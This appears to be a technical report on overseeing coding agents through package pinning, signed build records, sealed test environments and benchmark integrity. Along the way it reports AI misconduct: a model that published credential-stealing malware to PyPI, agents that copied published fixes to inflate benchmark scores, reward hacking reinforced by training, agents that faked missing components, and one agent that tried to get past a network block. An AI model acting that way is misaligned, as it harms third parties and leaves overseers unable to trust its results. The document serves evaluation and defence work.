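Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Trent cites research that found large numbers of these invented names, and notes that attackers can register them and wait for someone to follow the recommendation. Tencent (2026) describes a related risk, "ghost dependencies", in projects written by agents. If a model tends to choose the same packages in the same situations, an attacker can predict which ones to target.

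Suppose the `billing` agent tries to install a calendar library that doesn't exist. On an open network the install fails, unless an attacker has registered the name, in which case the agent installs the attacker's code. In a sealed container the install fails either way, and the overseer can see in the log which package the agent tried to install. A package proxy gives the same protection if it supplies only approved packages, but not if it fetches anything on request, because it would then deliver the attacker's package too.

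The danger returns when someone approves the request. If an overseer pins the package after checking only that it exists, the digest will preserve the attacker's code. The overseer also needs to find out who publishes the package, how long it has existed and whether other projects use it. A seven-day delay stops only names that an attacker registered in the past week.

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 shows that an agent can also create the missing package. As Trent recounts it, Claude Mythos 5 was connected to the real internet during a cybersecurity test because the test's isolation had failed. The setup instructions named a Python package that didn't exist. The model wrote a package with that name, included code to steal credentials, and published it on PyPI. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model had noted in its reasoning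 that publishing real malware would be wrong, but it went ahead, believing it was still in a simulation.

Pinning would have protected the owners of those 15 systems if they had installed only packages they had already approved. Stopping the model from publishing would have required blocking outbound network access, which pinning does not do.

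## Can signed records show how an agent's code was made?

Rebuilding `billing` takes a second machine and someone to run it, and it reveals little about the many dependencies that don't build reproducibly. Checking a signed record takes less work. Whoever builds the program writes down the source, tools and steps and signs the record, and the overseer checks the signature instead of rebuilding the program. The overseer then has to trust that the signer saw what happened and reported it honestly, so it matters who signs and whether the coding agent could have influenced the record.

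### What a signed statement contains

Many of these records use a format from in-toto, a framework for signed claims about the steps in making software. Under its *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which identifies one or more artifacts by digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. Two more fields give the format version and the predicate type, so that a program can parse the rest.

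For `billing`, the subject might be the digest of the finished package. The predicate might state that the company's build service made the package from a certain revision, with 200 listed dependencies. The build service puts the statement in an envelope and signs it. If anyone later changes the package, its digest no longer matches the subject, and if anyone edits the statement, the signature check fails. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that the envelope does not stop anyone from deleting the record.

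Signers also need keys, which they can lose or leak. Sigstore, a signing service, ties short-lived keys to people's existing accounts and records signatures in a log. The overseer still has to decide which accounts to trust.

SLSA (pronounced "salsa") is an industry specification that grades build records by how hard they are to forge.

| Build level | Requirement | What it takes to forge the record |
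|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Almost nothing |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
| 3 | Builds cannot affect one another, and build steps cannot reach the signing key | A flaw that most attackers could not exploit |

Level 3 matters for coding agents because an agent can edit build scripts. At Level 2, a script the agent wrote might be able to obtain the signing key and sign a false record.

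SLSA's *Requirements*, an early draft, had a fourth level that required hermetic builds. This level also required reproducible builds, but developers could opt out of that if they gave a reason. SLSA's *Security levels* explains that the level included hermetic builds because they guarantee that the record's list of dependencies is complete.

Version 1.0 of SLSA dropped the fourth level. Its maintainers expected the definition of a hermetic build to change and preferred to release a small, stable specification. In the current version (1.2), a future fourth level "may or may not" include pinned, hermetic and reproducible builds.

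As a result, the list of dependencies in a Level 3 record is only a best effort. If the build of `billing` downloaded a 201st package, the record might not include it, and `billing` would still meet Level 3. The level also covers only `billing` itself. Its 200 dependencies could have no records, because SLSA's maintainers did not want projects to have to wait for their suppliers.

An independent rebuild is one way to meet SLSA's requirements, but it is not mandatory. One reason is that a company with private source code would otherwise have to show it to outsiders or pay for several independent build systems of its own.

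### Letting the processor sign

Even at Level 3, the overseer has to trust the people who run the build service. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a build tool that shifts this trust to the maker of the processor. The tool runs each build in a trusted execution environment, here a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. The host machine's administrators can start or stop the virtual machine, but their software can't read or change what is inside.

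As the virtual machine starts, the processor measures each component it loads, including the firmware, the kernel and Kettle itself. It keeps a running digest *m* and updates it for each component *c*:

m′ = H(m ‖ H(c))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value, called the launch measurement, depends on every component and their order, so changing even a kernel setting produces a different measurement.

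Kettle then fetches the source and dependencies, checks them against the lockfile, and runs the project's ordinary build. It writes a provenance record with the digests of the inputs and outputs, and asks the processor for a signed report. The report contains the launch measurement and a 64-byte field that Kettle fills in:

report data = SHA-256(provenance) ‖ nonce

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The nonce is a one-time number supplied by whoever requested the build, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The signing key stays inside the processor, and its certificate can be traced to AMD or Intel.

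An overseer who receives `billing` with these records makes three checks:

1. The signature comes from a genuine processor, the nonce is right, and the launch measurement belongs to a trusted release of Kettle.
2. The hash of the provenance record matches the one in the report.
3. The digest of `billing` matches the one in the provenance record.

This takes one signature check and a few comparisons, with no second build. The build doesn't have to be reproducible either, so an embedded date is not a problem.

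Kettle can also help when the inputs are private. It hashes the input digests in pairs until only one remains, so the company could prove that a particular library went into `billing` by revealing about eight digests, without naming the other 199 packages. The company can check the virtual machine before sending any source code, and then send the code encrypted. Someone else's machine can therefore do the build without its owner seeing the code, which partly answers the objection about private source.

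Arko and Asad exclude physical attacks from their guarantee and acknowledge that flaws in the processor would break it. They also plan to put a sandbox between Kettle and the project's build scripts, but have not done so yet. Without it, a malicious script might interfere with the program recording it, which is a concern if a coding agent wrote the script. Their account of the network is inconsistent. They say Kettle cuts off the network after fetching the inputs, but they list cutting it off in the kernel as future work. They argue that the chain of signatures holds without these additions. It does, but it protects whatever record the virtual machine produces, even if that record is false.

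### What does the measurement refer to?

A launch measurement is only a hash, so the processor can certify that software with a certain measurement ran, but not what that software does. To find out, someone has to read the source code, build it and get the same measurement. Otherwise the overseer has to trust the developer. Kettle's developers make their virtual machine image reproducible so that outsiders can do this check once for each release of Kettle and rely on the result for every later build made with that release.

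Few deployments on secure hardware let outsiders rebuild the software from source and check it against a published measurement. The September 2026 study *They don't care about this* examined 115 deployments, drawn from a list of open-source projects and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. Of these, 88 lacked public source code, a published measurement to compare it with, or both. The researchers reproduced seven of the other 27 from public instructions and three more with the developers' help, for a total of 10 of 115, or 9%. Excluding the 31 academic prototypes, none of which was reproducible, raises the rate only to 12%.

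Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises to keep its users' data private, publishes its source code, and its servers can prove that they run on genuine secure hardware. But the version for Intel's SGX technology includes a signature made with an undisclosed key, and the signature affects the measurement. A user can confirm that the hardware is running a program with a known measurement, but can't confirm that the program was built from the published code. The user therefore has to trust the developers, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers were able to reproduce a newer version for AMD processors.

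Some of the failures had simple causes. For one version of CCF, Microsoft's framework for shared applications, the only missing detail was the name of the build directory. Tools that pin their inputs seemed to help: three of seven non-academic projects using Bazel, Nix or Yocto were reproducible, compared with three of 57 whose build system the researchers couldn't identify. Lack of motivation seems to be the bigger obstacle. Of 12 developers interviewed, only one called reproducibility a priority. Another had assigned an employee to it full time, and the work took five or six weeks. That much work is easier to justify for a build tool that thousands of projects share than for a single application.

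### Proving a compilation mathematically

In *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, Ron and Monperrus (2026) run a compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, without secure hardware. This kind of virtual machine is software that runs a program and produces a mathematical proof that it ran correctly. It records every instruction and memory access and turns them into a system of equations that only a genuine run can satisfy.

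The builder and the overseer agree beforehand on a digest of the compiler. After compiling, the builder sends a receipt containing the proof, the digest of the source code and the compiled output. The overseer hashes the source code, compares the digests and checks the proof. Verification failed every time Ron and Monperrus changed the compiler, the source code or the output, or attached an old proof to different source code.

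The method was tested on 252 C files, 200 of them randomly generated and 52 from the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libsodium. A typical random file took 0.009 seconds to compile normally and 79 seconds with a proof, more than 8,000 times as long. Checking the proof took about 50 seconds. The largest receipt was 114 megabytes, for an 83-kilobyte source file.

Ron and Monperrus argue that the builder generates the proof only once, and any number of people can then check it with little computation. On these files, though, recompiling would have been thousands of times faster than checking. Checking time barely grows with file size, so checking a proof could be faster than repeating a build that takes several minutes. But if proving remains about 10,000 times slower than compiling, a one-minute build would take about a week to prove. The experiments also used a small teaching compiler and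 single files rather than whole programs. Proofs are getting faster, and the method may become practical, but for now rebuilding is the better option for an overseer who can do it.

The table compares the options for the finished `billing` package.

| Method | What the overseer does | What the overseer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rebuild | Builds again and compares digests | The second machine and the build tools |
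| Signed record at Level 3 | Checks the signature and compares the record with what was expected | The build service |
| Kettle | Checks a signature from the processor and compares digests | The processor's maker and Kettle |
| Zero-knowledge compilation | Checks a proof | The proof software and the compiler |

### Records of the agent's work

All four methods start from a finished revision of the source code. SLSA defines source as something that people directly wrote or reviewed, and its build records trace a package back only to that source. If a coding agent wrote the late-fee patch, a perfect build record would show which revision went into `billing` but not how the agent produced the patch. Version 1.2 of SLSA added separate rules for how a project accepts a source revision, but these do not record an agent's session.

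Kainan and Hershman propose such a record. They work for JFrog, which sells software for storing packages and build records and would benefit if the idea were widely adopted. Their record is an in-toto statement whose subject is the agent's commit (a saved revision in version control). The predicate names the harness, model and tools, and can include the task and any guidelines the agent received. It lists the log of every session that contributed to the commit, with a digest of each log. It also names an owner accountable for the work and any human reviewers.

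A program connected to the harness collects the logs. It may receive events from the harness, read the harness's own transcript, or watch the traffic between the agent and its model and tools. The logs and the signing key have to be somewhere the agent's tools can't reach. Before the company merges or releases the code, a gate checks the signature, the commit and the digest of each log, and blocks the change if anything is missing. GitHub treats a skipped check as a pass, so the gate has to report a failure when it finds no record.

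According to Kainan and Hershman, a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record includes every relevant fact or that its contents are true. For example, a session that never reached the collector is missing from the record. Their paper describes the design but reports no results from using it.

The next table shows what a record of the `billing` patch might contain. In this example, an outside auditor can see the repository, the stored image and the logs. The starting image is an addition to the format and would fit in its space for custom data.

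| Field | Entry | Can the auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Digest of the revision with the 14-line patch | Yes, by fetching the revision |
| Base commit | The revision before the patch | Yes, from the project's history |
| Starting image | Digest of the sealed image | Partly: the image exists, but the agent may have used another |
| Harness | Name and version | No |
| Model | The model requested and the model actually used | No, unless the provider confirms it |
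| Tools | Reading files, writing files, running commands | Only against the session log |
| Session log | Location and digest | Partly: nobody has changed it since signing, but it may be incomplete |
| Guidelines | Digest of the company's late-fee rules | Partly: the document is the right one, but the agent may have ignored it |
| Task | Link to the bug report | Partly: the report exists, but someone has to judge whether the patch fixes it |
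| Owner | The developer who assigned the task | Yes, by asking the developer |
| Reviewer | The same developer | Partly: the repository may show an approval, but not how careful it was |

The auditor can confirm most of the digests but has to take much of the rest on trust. Replaying the recorded commands would test the results in the log, but it wouldn't show which model chose the commands. The format lets a company omit the model and the reviewer from the record, so if the overseer needs them, the company's rules have to require them. In Kainan and Hershman's example of a developer working with an agent, the owner and the reviewer are the same person, so "reviewed" may mean only that the person using the agent accepted its work.

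A sample log in the paper happens to show how a signed record can be wrong. The agent reports adding a rate limiter to a new file, but the log gives the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. The digest is presumably a placeholder, since the examples don't come from real sessions. But a signature over that log would still be valid, and only someone who compared the digest with the committed file would notice the discrepancy.

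### Deciding what a record can prove

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, suggests deciding in advance what each source of evidence is able to establish. For a piece of evidence *e*,

trusted(e) = claimed(e) ∩ capable(source of e)

where ∩ means the properties that appear in both sets. A signed build record may establish how someone built a package, but not that the package meets its requirements. Suppose the collector's record for `billing` is meant to establish which commit the agent made and that the patch handles February correctly. The collector can establish the commit but has no way to know about February. Under Koch's strict rule, the gate rejects a record that claims too much, rather than accepting the part it can trust.

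Koch would also apply Jarmak's rule about test results to every kind of evidence, so a reviewer's approval of the agent's first `billing` patch should not count as approval of the second.

Kainan and Hershman suggest having another model read the session logs, judge whether the agent followed the company's policies, and sign its verdict. The signature would show that the model gave that verdict, but the verdict could still be wrong. In the restart experiments described earlier, AI judges were poor at finding where a session went wrong.

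The records are more useful for tracing a known problem. When AIR disclosed the Plugin4Shell flaw, a company with such records could have searched for every session that used an affected plugin and found the resulting commits. Without the records, it would have had to ask its developers what they remembered. The search would miss unrecorded sessions, but the company could still use a partial list to decide where to look first.

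A closed environment would make the list more complete, for the same reason that SLSA's early draft required hermetic builds. If the agent's container can connect to the outside only through a recording proxy, every call the agent makes to another model or an outside tool leaves a record. The company could then require every agent-written commit to come from such a container. But the company still couldn't rule out that a developer had asked a different agent on a personal laptop and pasted in the answer.

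## What have closed test environments shown about coding agents?

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that the developers of public software have already fixed. Those fixes are still online, so an agent with internet access can sometimes find and copy them. In 2026 several research teams searched agents' logs for such copying and reran agents with the network closed. They found that some agents copy a great deal when they can, and that a passing score doesn't show whether an agent copied. Closed environments have also shown how often agents leave mistakes in their work when nobody checks it, although that finding depends more on hidden tests than on the closed network.

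### Copied solutions

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 software projects. While revising it, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks counted as solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. Its success on the other 114, about a third, seems to have depended on copying.

Some of the 114 would probably have failed anyway, because agents don't solve the same tasks each time. Dan and colleagues report that when a parallel project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocked such leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should have produced about as many changes each way, so most of the 186 losses probably came from blocking the leaks.

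Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with its own agent, audited 731 runs from the same benchmark. According to the original post, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the agent found the fix on the web in 57% of all runs (about 417) and in the project's stored history in 9% (about 66). *Arctic-SWE*, a paper about training coding agents, instead gives these percentages as shares of the "reward hacks" (ways of scoring well without doing the intended task). *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the non-profit research institute MIRI, dates the audit to June 2026 and correctly reports its main result, that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution.

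For the audit, a second model read each task and Claude Opus 4.8's full trajectory, without seeing whether the run had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the answer. Jain reports no comparison of the model's judgments with those of human readers. Recognising a download of the published fix should be easier than finding where a session went wrong, which AI judges did badly in the restart experiments described earlier.

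Jain then removed the project history, limited the network to package registries, and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. If Opus 4.8 retrieved the published fix in 63% of its original successes, those tasks contributed about 55 points to its score. It lost only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without the fix, which is close to the two-thirds that held up for Dan and colleagues. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the stricter setup blocked legitimate help, such as online documentation.

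OpenAI reported that scores on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Copying may explain part of that rise, since Jain's gaps were larger for newer Claude models than for older ones.

### Answers inside the container

Blocking the network does not stop a coding agent from finding the answer if the container image already includes it. *Arctic-SWE* compared 60 trials of a Qwen model in an ordinary container with 60 in a sealed one. The agent retrieved the answer or read the hidden tests in 19 of the ordinary trials and none of the sealed ones. In 17 of those 19 trials it used the project history stored in the container, and in 7 it used the network, including some where it used both.

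The agent solved 65% of the tasks in the ordinary container and 50% in the sealed one. With only 60 trials in each container, that difference could be due to chance, but the difference between 19 and none is very unlikely to be.

Training can make this behaviour much more common. In one training run where the containers still held the later project history, the share of attempts that looked there rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The agent earned a reward whenever its patch passed, so training reinforced searching for an answer as well as fixing bugs. *Arctic-SWE* also describes a run in which nobody noticed for 240 steps that the history was still there, because the removal process could fail without stopping the run. The harness now checks that no later history remains, whatever the removal command reports. An overseer should likewise test the sealed image rather than only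 confirm that the sealing script ran.

An image can also contain a clue that the task has already been solved. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program. The image included a version of jq from after the fix, so the bug did not appear when the agent tried to reproduce it. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the solution. The newer version of jq was an undeclared input, much like the host compilers that leaked into Bazel builds.

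### A gap of 25 points

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) studied whether the harness affects how well an agent does. Their early runs on SWE-bench Verified had an open network, so they searched the agents' commands for signs that an agent had fetched the published fix. Models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families had done so in 312 of 439 trials, or 71%. Of those 312 trials, the agent cited the number of the bug report or proposed change behind the task in 152, and then edited a file in 310. Claude models fetched the fix in 4 of 445 trials.

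Among the DeepSeek and Qwen trials, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. (By coincidence, 71% is also the share of trials that fetched the fix.) The 25-point gap could overstate or understate how much fetching the fix helped, because the agents chose when to look for it. If they looked only on easy tasks, which they would solve 96% of the time anyway, and not on hard ones, which they solve 71% of the time, the figures would be the same even if the fix made no difference. If they looked mainly when they were stuck, the fix would have helped by more than 25 points.

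The two groups may also contain different mixes of models and harnesses. Trials that used the network without finding the fix belong to neither group. Some agents that never went online may have remembered the fix from training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated.

A fairer test runs the same agent on the same tasks with the network open and closed, as Cursor did, and repeats each run. Repetition matters because rerunning the same agent can change the result. In Liu and Han's study, it changed the outcome of 13% of their 45 hardest tasks in a typical pair of runs. Changing the harness also changed 13%, so comparing one run with each harness could easily have suggested a difference that wasn't there.

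Liu and Han discarded all their open-network scores and enforced the offline rule through the network instead of relying on the prompt. In the new runs, the agent could reach only its model and a machine that supplied packages.

### Why the rates differ so much

In an earlier count, NIST, the US standards agency, found that at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs showed successes that depended on newer code from the internet. NIST had left the network open so that agents could install packages. The table compares the counts.

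| Source | Model and benchmark | What the source counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | SWE-bench Verified | Successes that used newer code | At least 0.1% |
| Liu and Han | Claude models, SWE-bench Verified | Fetching the fix | 0.9% |
| Dan and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Contacting a site that hosts code | 5.0% |
| *Arctic-SWE* | Qwen3.8-27B, SWE-bench Pro | Using leaked answers or tests | 32% |
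| Jain | Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | Finding the fix on the web | 57% |
| Liu and Han | DeepSeek and Qwen models, SWE-bench Verified | Fetching the fix | 71% |

These sources counted different things, so readers can't use the percentages to rank the models. The Claude figures range from 0.9% to 57% across different benchmarks and model versions. The prompt matters too, as Jain saw more attempts to find the answer after telling the model to keep working without stopping. An overseer therefore can't use a low rate from one study to justify leaving the network open in another setting.

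### The locked protocol

Dan and colleagues call their solution a locked protocol. Its first part is the network rule described earlier, under which the agent can reach only its model while it works. Allowing only one address is stricter than blocking a list of websites, as SWE-Bench Pro Verified does, because the list could miss a copy of the fix somewhere else. With the network open, Opus 5 contacted sites that host code in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the task's own project. The locked protocol prevented all of this, and it blocked a request that one agent tried to get past it.

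The second part of the protocol changes how the agent's work is graded. The original harness ran the hidden tests in the container the agent had just used. It first restored the test files but not other software, so an agent could change its grade without fixing the bug. The new harness takes the grade from a re-run of the tests in a clean container. If that grade differs from the one in the agent's container, the harness does two more clean re-runs and uses the majority result of the three clean runs, which reduces the effect of unreliable tests.

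The clean re-run showed that a few agents, unable to download a component because the network was closed, had built a fake one outside their patch. Gemini did this in three tasks, and Opus 5 and a model called Inkling did too. Every such patch passed in the agent's container and failed in the clean one, where the fake component was missing. The agents may not have been trying to deceive anyone, since a human developer might also write a temporary stand-in to get the tests running. But anyone who closes the network and still grades in the agent's own container may accept patches that work only there.

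A clean re-run won't catch a fake component inside the patch, because the harness copies it over with the rest of the patch. Dan and colleagues therefore also search the patches for imitation libraries.

Closing the network and using a clean container could not fix faulty tests. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 141 of them, the main fault was tests that required something the instructions didn't mention. Another 34 had tests that were too weak. The tests for one new cache covered only how it should handle failures, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing complaints about 200 tasks, or about two hours per task. They accepted a rewritten instruction only after a second engineer had solved the task from the new text alone.

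The revised benchmark has 642 tasks. Under the locked protocol, the systems in the main comparison solved 87.2% to 99.4% of them, so the best ones evidently don't need to look up the fixes to do well.

### Twenty requests in a row

SWE-bench Pro tests one change at a time, starting from code that people wrote. Cuadron and Gupta designed BOBA-Bench to find out what happens when an agent builds on its own work. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, and each chain follows part of the history of one of 140 open-source projects. The agent works offline in a sealed image and starts each request from the code it left after the last one.

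After each request, a grader starts a clean run and re-runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and it gets the next request even if it failed the last one. Before releasing a chain, Cuadron and Gupta checked that the developers' own changes passed at all 20 stages in the same sealed image.

The ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests when they took them one at a time, but only 51% of chains. Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. If an agent completes each request with probability *p*, and the requests are independent, the chance that it completes all *n* is

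P(all *n* succeed) = pⁿ

With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 20, this is about 36%. The agents completed 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. The 51% is higher because it includes every chain whose final code passes all the tests, even if the agent made a mistake and later fixed it.

The requests are not independent, though, because a mistake makes later requests harder. Opus 5 completed 95.8% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, 92.2% when one was, and 61.1% when three or more were. Part of this drop is because some stretches of a project are harder than others. To separate the two effects, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' correct code. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often there than on code with an undetected mistake.

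Whether the agent or the developers had written the existing code mattered much less. When the agent's earlier work had passed all its tests, the next request succeeded, on average, only about one percentage point less often than it did on the developers' code. Sealed images helped make these comparisons possible because each attempt could start with the same tools and packages, and only the existing code had to differ.

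### One message, and many poor reviews

In another experiment, each time the agent missed a request, it received one message saying that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59% on average. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 points depending on the model, and for three of the ten models it could have been chance. With repairs, the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked also rose by 3 to 9 points, and each chain needed 47 to 294 more model calls.

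In a further test of two models, telling the model once which tests had failed helped about as much as telling it three times only that something was wrong. False alarms did little harm if they were rare. When Cuadron and Gupta wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most two points.

Another agent would be a convenient but unreliable source of such messages. As noted earlier, AI reviewers were right only 53% of the time, and guessing would have scored 50% because half of the code was correct. Each reviewer worked in a fresh container and could write and run its own tests. Seven of the ten models were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all GPT models, were strict, rejecting 41% to 58% of the correct code. These three accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code.

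The best reviewer, Opus 5.5, rejected 23% of the wrong code and 7.8% of the correct code. At those rates, if it reviewed 1,000 changes of which 50 were wrong, it would reject about 12 of the wrong changes and let the other 38 through. It would also reject about 74 correct changes, so about six out of every seven rejections would be false alarms.

The exact figures may be off because models wrote the descriptions of the requests, using the hidden tests as a guide, and people have not yet reviewed them. A description that leaves something out could make an agent fail unfairly. Two strong models, working from the developers' code, never solved about one request in five. But in the chains, agents passed those requests only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than other requests, so those requests can't account for much of the gap between 95% and 51%.

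### How much did isolation contribute?

The next table separates the contributions of the closed network, the clean re-run and the hidden tests.

| Result | Closed network | Clean re-run | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 237 of 351 copied solves held up | Essential, because it took away the published fixes | Not needed | Decided which solves held up |
| A few agents faked components | Blocked the real downloads | Essential, because it left the fakes behind | Failed without the fakes |
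| 312 of 439 trials fetched the fix | None, because the network was open | Not needed | Not needed for the count |
| Agents completed 51% of chains | Ruled out looking up later code | Kept leftovers from affecting the grade | Essential |
| One message raised this to 59% | Same as for the 51% | Same as for the 51% | Essential, because they triggered the message |
| Reviewers were right 53% of the time | Ruled out looking up the fix | Confirmed the grades in a sealed environment | Essential, because they settled which code was correct |

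The counts of copied fixes came from reading the logs of open runs, so overseers can discover this behaviour without isolation. However, with an open network, someone has to search every trajectory for lookups, as Cursor's auditor model did 731 times. Isolation reduces this reading because an overseer can check once that the network is closed and the image is clean, which rules out lookups in every run that uses that setup.

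Cuadron and Gupta did not run any chains with an open network, so their results don't show what isolation added. The closed network makes the 51% easier to interpret, because no agent could have downloaded the project's later code. But only the hidden tests could reveal that a finished request was wrong.

### Do the findings apply to everyday work?

Copying a published fix defeats the purpose of a benchmark, but at work it may be the quickest correct solution. Jain recommends the strict setup only for tests based on old public bugs, and prefers tests from private code, where agents can use their normal tools. Nobody has published a fix for the late-fee bug in `billing`, so an agent with an open network would have no fix to copy. An overseer might still want to know where an agent found its code, for example to check the licence.

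Testing agents on private code doesn't always stop them from finding the solutions. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a benchmark that the company Superconductor built from changes to its own software. Agents recovered the solutions from the project's history and from records of earlier changes. A company that tests agents on its own past bugs before choosing one could therefore overestimate their ability, as can happen with public benchmarks.

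How often agents look for shortcuts in one setting is weak evidence of how often they will in another. Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point when Cursor sealed the test environment. But MIRI cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the same model tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a different benchmark. Models can also sometimes identify a test, as in the jq example, and may behave differently when they identify the work as real.

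BOBA-Bench is closer to everyday work in that each change builds on the last. But its projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of the first chain, and all but one are mainly in Python. Its agents also get no feedback across 20 requests. In a real company, a colleague or customer would probably notice some of the mistakes and complain, and the single message roughly imitates such a complaint.

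That message depends on a mistake being visible. If the `billing` agent broke the login page, somebody would report it the same day. But the wrong length for February would have no effect before 2028, and by then the company might have built many other features on the same table. Cuadron and Gupta recommend trying out each change before asking for the next one. For `billing`, that should include dates the agent's own tests left out, such as 28 February in a leap year.

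## Who builds the closed environment, and can agents do it?

To build a closed environment, someone has to find and download everything the project needs, then confirm that the project still builds and passes its tests with the network off. Agents can now do most of this, often for less than a dollar per project in model fees. But an environment can pass its checks without working properly, which is a serious problem if an overseer uses it to judge other agents.

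### Why sealing a project is laborious

Projects rarely list everything they need. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu et al., 2026) describes a project called Auralis that uses the Python package `sounddevice`. The package installed normally, but importing it failed because PortAudio, a separate library for recording and playing sound, was missing. PortAudio isn't a Python package, so a Python lockfile wouldn't list it. Another program may already have installed it on a developer's laptop, in which case nobody notices the omission until the project moves to an empty container. Whoever is sealing the project then has to install the library, run everything again and see what fails next.

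Nix exposes more of these gaps because its sandbox is almost empty. *Vibenix* (Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks for `git` at a fixed path where Nix doesn't put it. Such a program can build successfully but fail when someone runs it. Rust packages can also run their own build scripts, and Cargo's lockfile doesn't cover what those scripts use, so even the colour library in `greet` could have an unlisted requirement. The work continues after the first successful build because every update can break something. *Vibenix* cites research that found organisations leaving Bazel because maintaining it took more resources than they expected.

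A common approach is to prepare the environment online and then test it offline. In *ProgramGym* (2026), an agent writes one script that downloads the tools and dependencies and another that compiles the program without a network, so the build fails if anything is missing. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) also requires the agent to account for every dependency it suspects by showing where it came from, explaining why the tests don't need it or why nobody can install it, or saying that it couldn't tell.

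### Vibenix and the recipes that only seem to work

Vibenix is an agent that writes Nix recipes. It summarises a project, picks a template for the project's language, and has Nix build the result in its sandbox. If the build fails, the model reads the log, edits the recipe and tries again. Its recipe for the Python library stackstac lists seven Python dependencies. Comments show that Vibenix added two of them later, one as a missing dependency and the other after reviewing the recipe.

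In the first evaluation, published in February 2026, Schwaighofer, Monis and colleagues reported that Vibenix built 424 of 472 packages (89.8%). They checked 48 packages by hand and found that only 22 (45.8%) worked correctly. An optional refinement stage, in which the model runs the finished package in a virtual machine and corrects the problems it finds, raised that to 40 (83.3%). In 14 cases, the refinement stage fixed a library that Vibenix had packaged as a standalone application, which meant other programs couldn't import it.

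An extended version from October gives similar results. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, Vibenix built 95.3% of 466 packages. In a manual check of 100 packages, 47% worked before refinement and 82% after. A rival tool that writes a recipe in one attempt, without seeing build results, built only 5.6%. People had already packaged all the test software for Nix, and Monis and colleagues left out packages that needed source code changes, so the success rate on arbitrary software is probably lower.

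The improvement did not show up in the automated checks. Monis and colleagues ran the tests that Nix's human maintainers had written for the same packages, where such tests existed. The pass rate was 86% without refinement and 85% with it. They suspect that recipes of the wrong type skipped some of the tests, which would have made the unrefined packages look better than they were.

Refined recipes cost an average of $0.33 each in model fees, compared with about $0.14 without refinement. If none of the 200 packages in `billing` already had a recipe, Vibenix could write refined ones for about $66. At the October rates, about 14 would not build, and a person would have to identify the roughly 33 faulty recipes among those that did.

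An overseer can at least read the recipe (the one for stackstac is 43 lines long), and Nix enforces it regardless of who wrote it. The pins deserve more caution because Vibenix doesn't know a download's correct hash in advance. It enters a dummy value, runs Nix to get the hash of the file it downloaded, and copies that into the recipe. Human packagers do the same, but someone still has to decide whether that first download was trustworthy.

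### HerAgent's checkpoints

Most coding agents work in ordinary containers rather than Nix. Setting up a container is difficult partly because a mistake may not cause an error until much later. Li and colleagues describe an agent's attempt to set up DataHub. At step 7, the agent installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript. The installation succeeded, but DataHub's web interface failed at step 14 because one of its tools needed an older hashing method that this version of Node had dropped. Undoing step 14 would leave the wrong version of Node in place, while starting again would throw away the earlier steps that were fine.

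HerAgent divides the work into blocks, each with its own short check and a single purpose, such as installing system libraries or preparing the test tools. After each block that passes, HerAgent saves a snapshot of the container, called a checkpoint. If a block fails, HerAgent returns to the previous checkpoint and tries to repair the block. If an earlier block seems to be the cause, it returns to the checkpoint before that block and repeats everything from there. For DataHub, that means going back to just before the block that installed Node. At the end, HerAgent runs the whole sequence in a clean container and accepts the setup only if it works there too.

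The clean run matters because an agent can repair the live container without adding the repair to the script, much as the `billing` agent relied on a time-zone file that nobody else would receive. Li and colleagues tested a version of HerAgent that didn't save its repairs. On SetupBench, a benchmark of setup tasks, it finished all its blocks in 66.7% of projects, but only 37.0% of projects worked from a clean start and 25.9% passed the benchmark's own test. The full version scored 96.3%, 96.3% and 90.7% on the same three measures.

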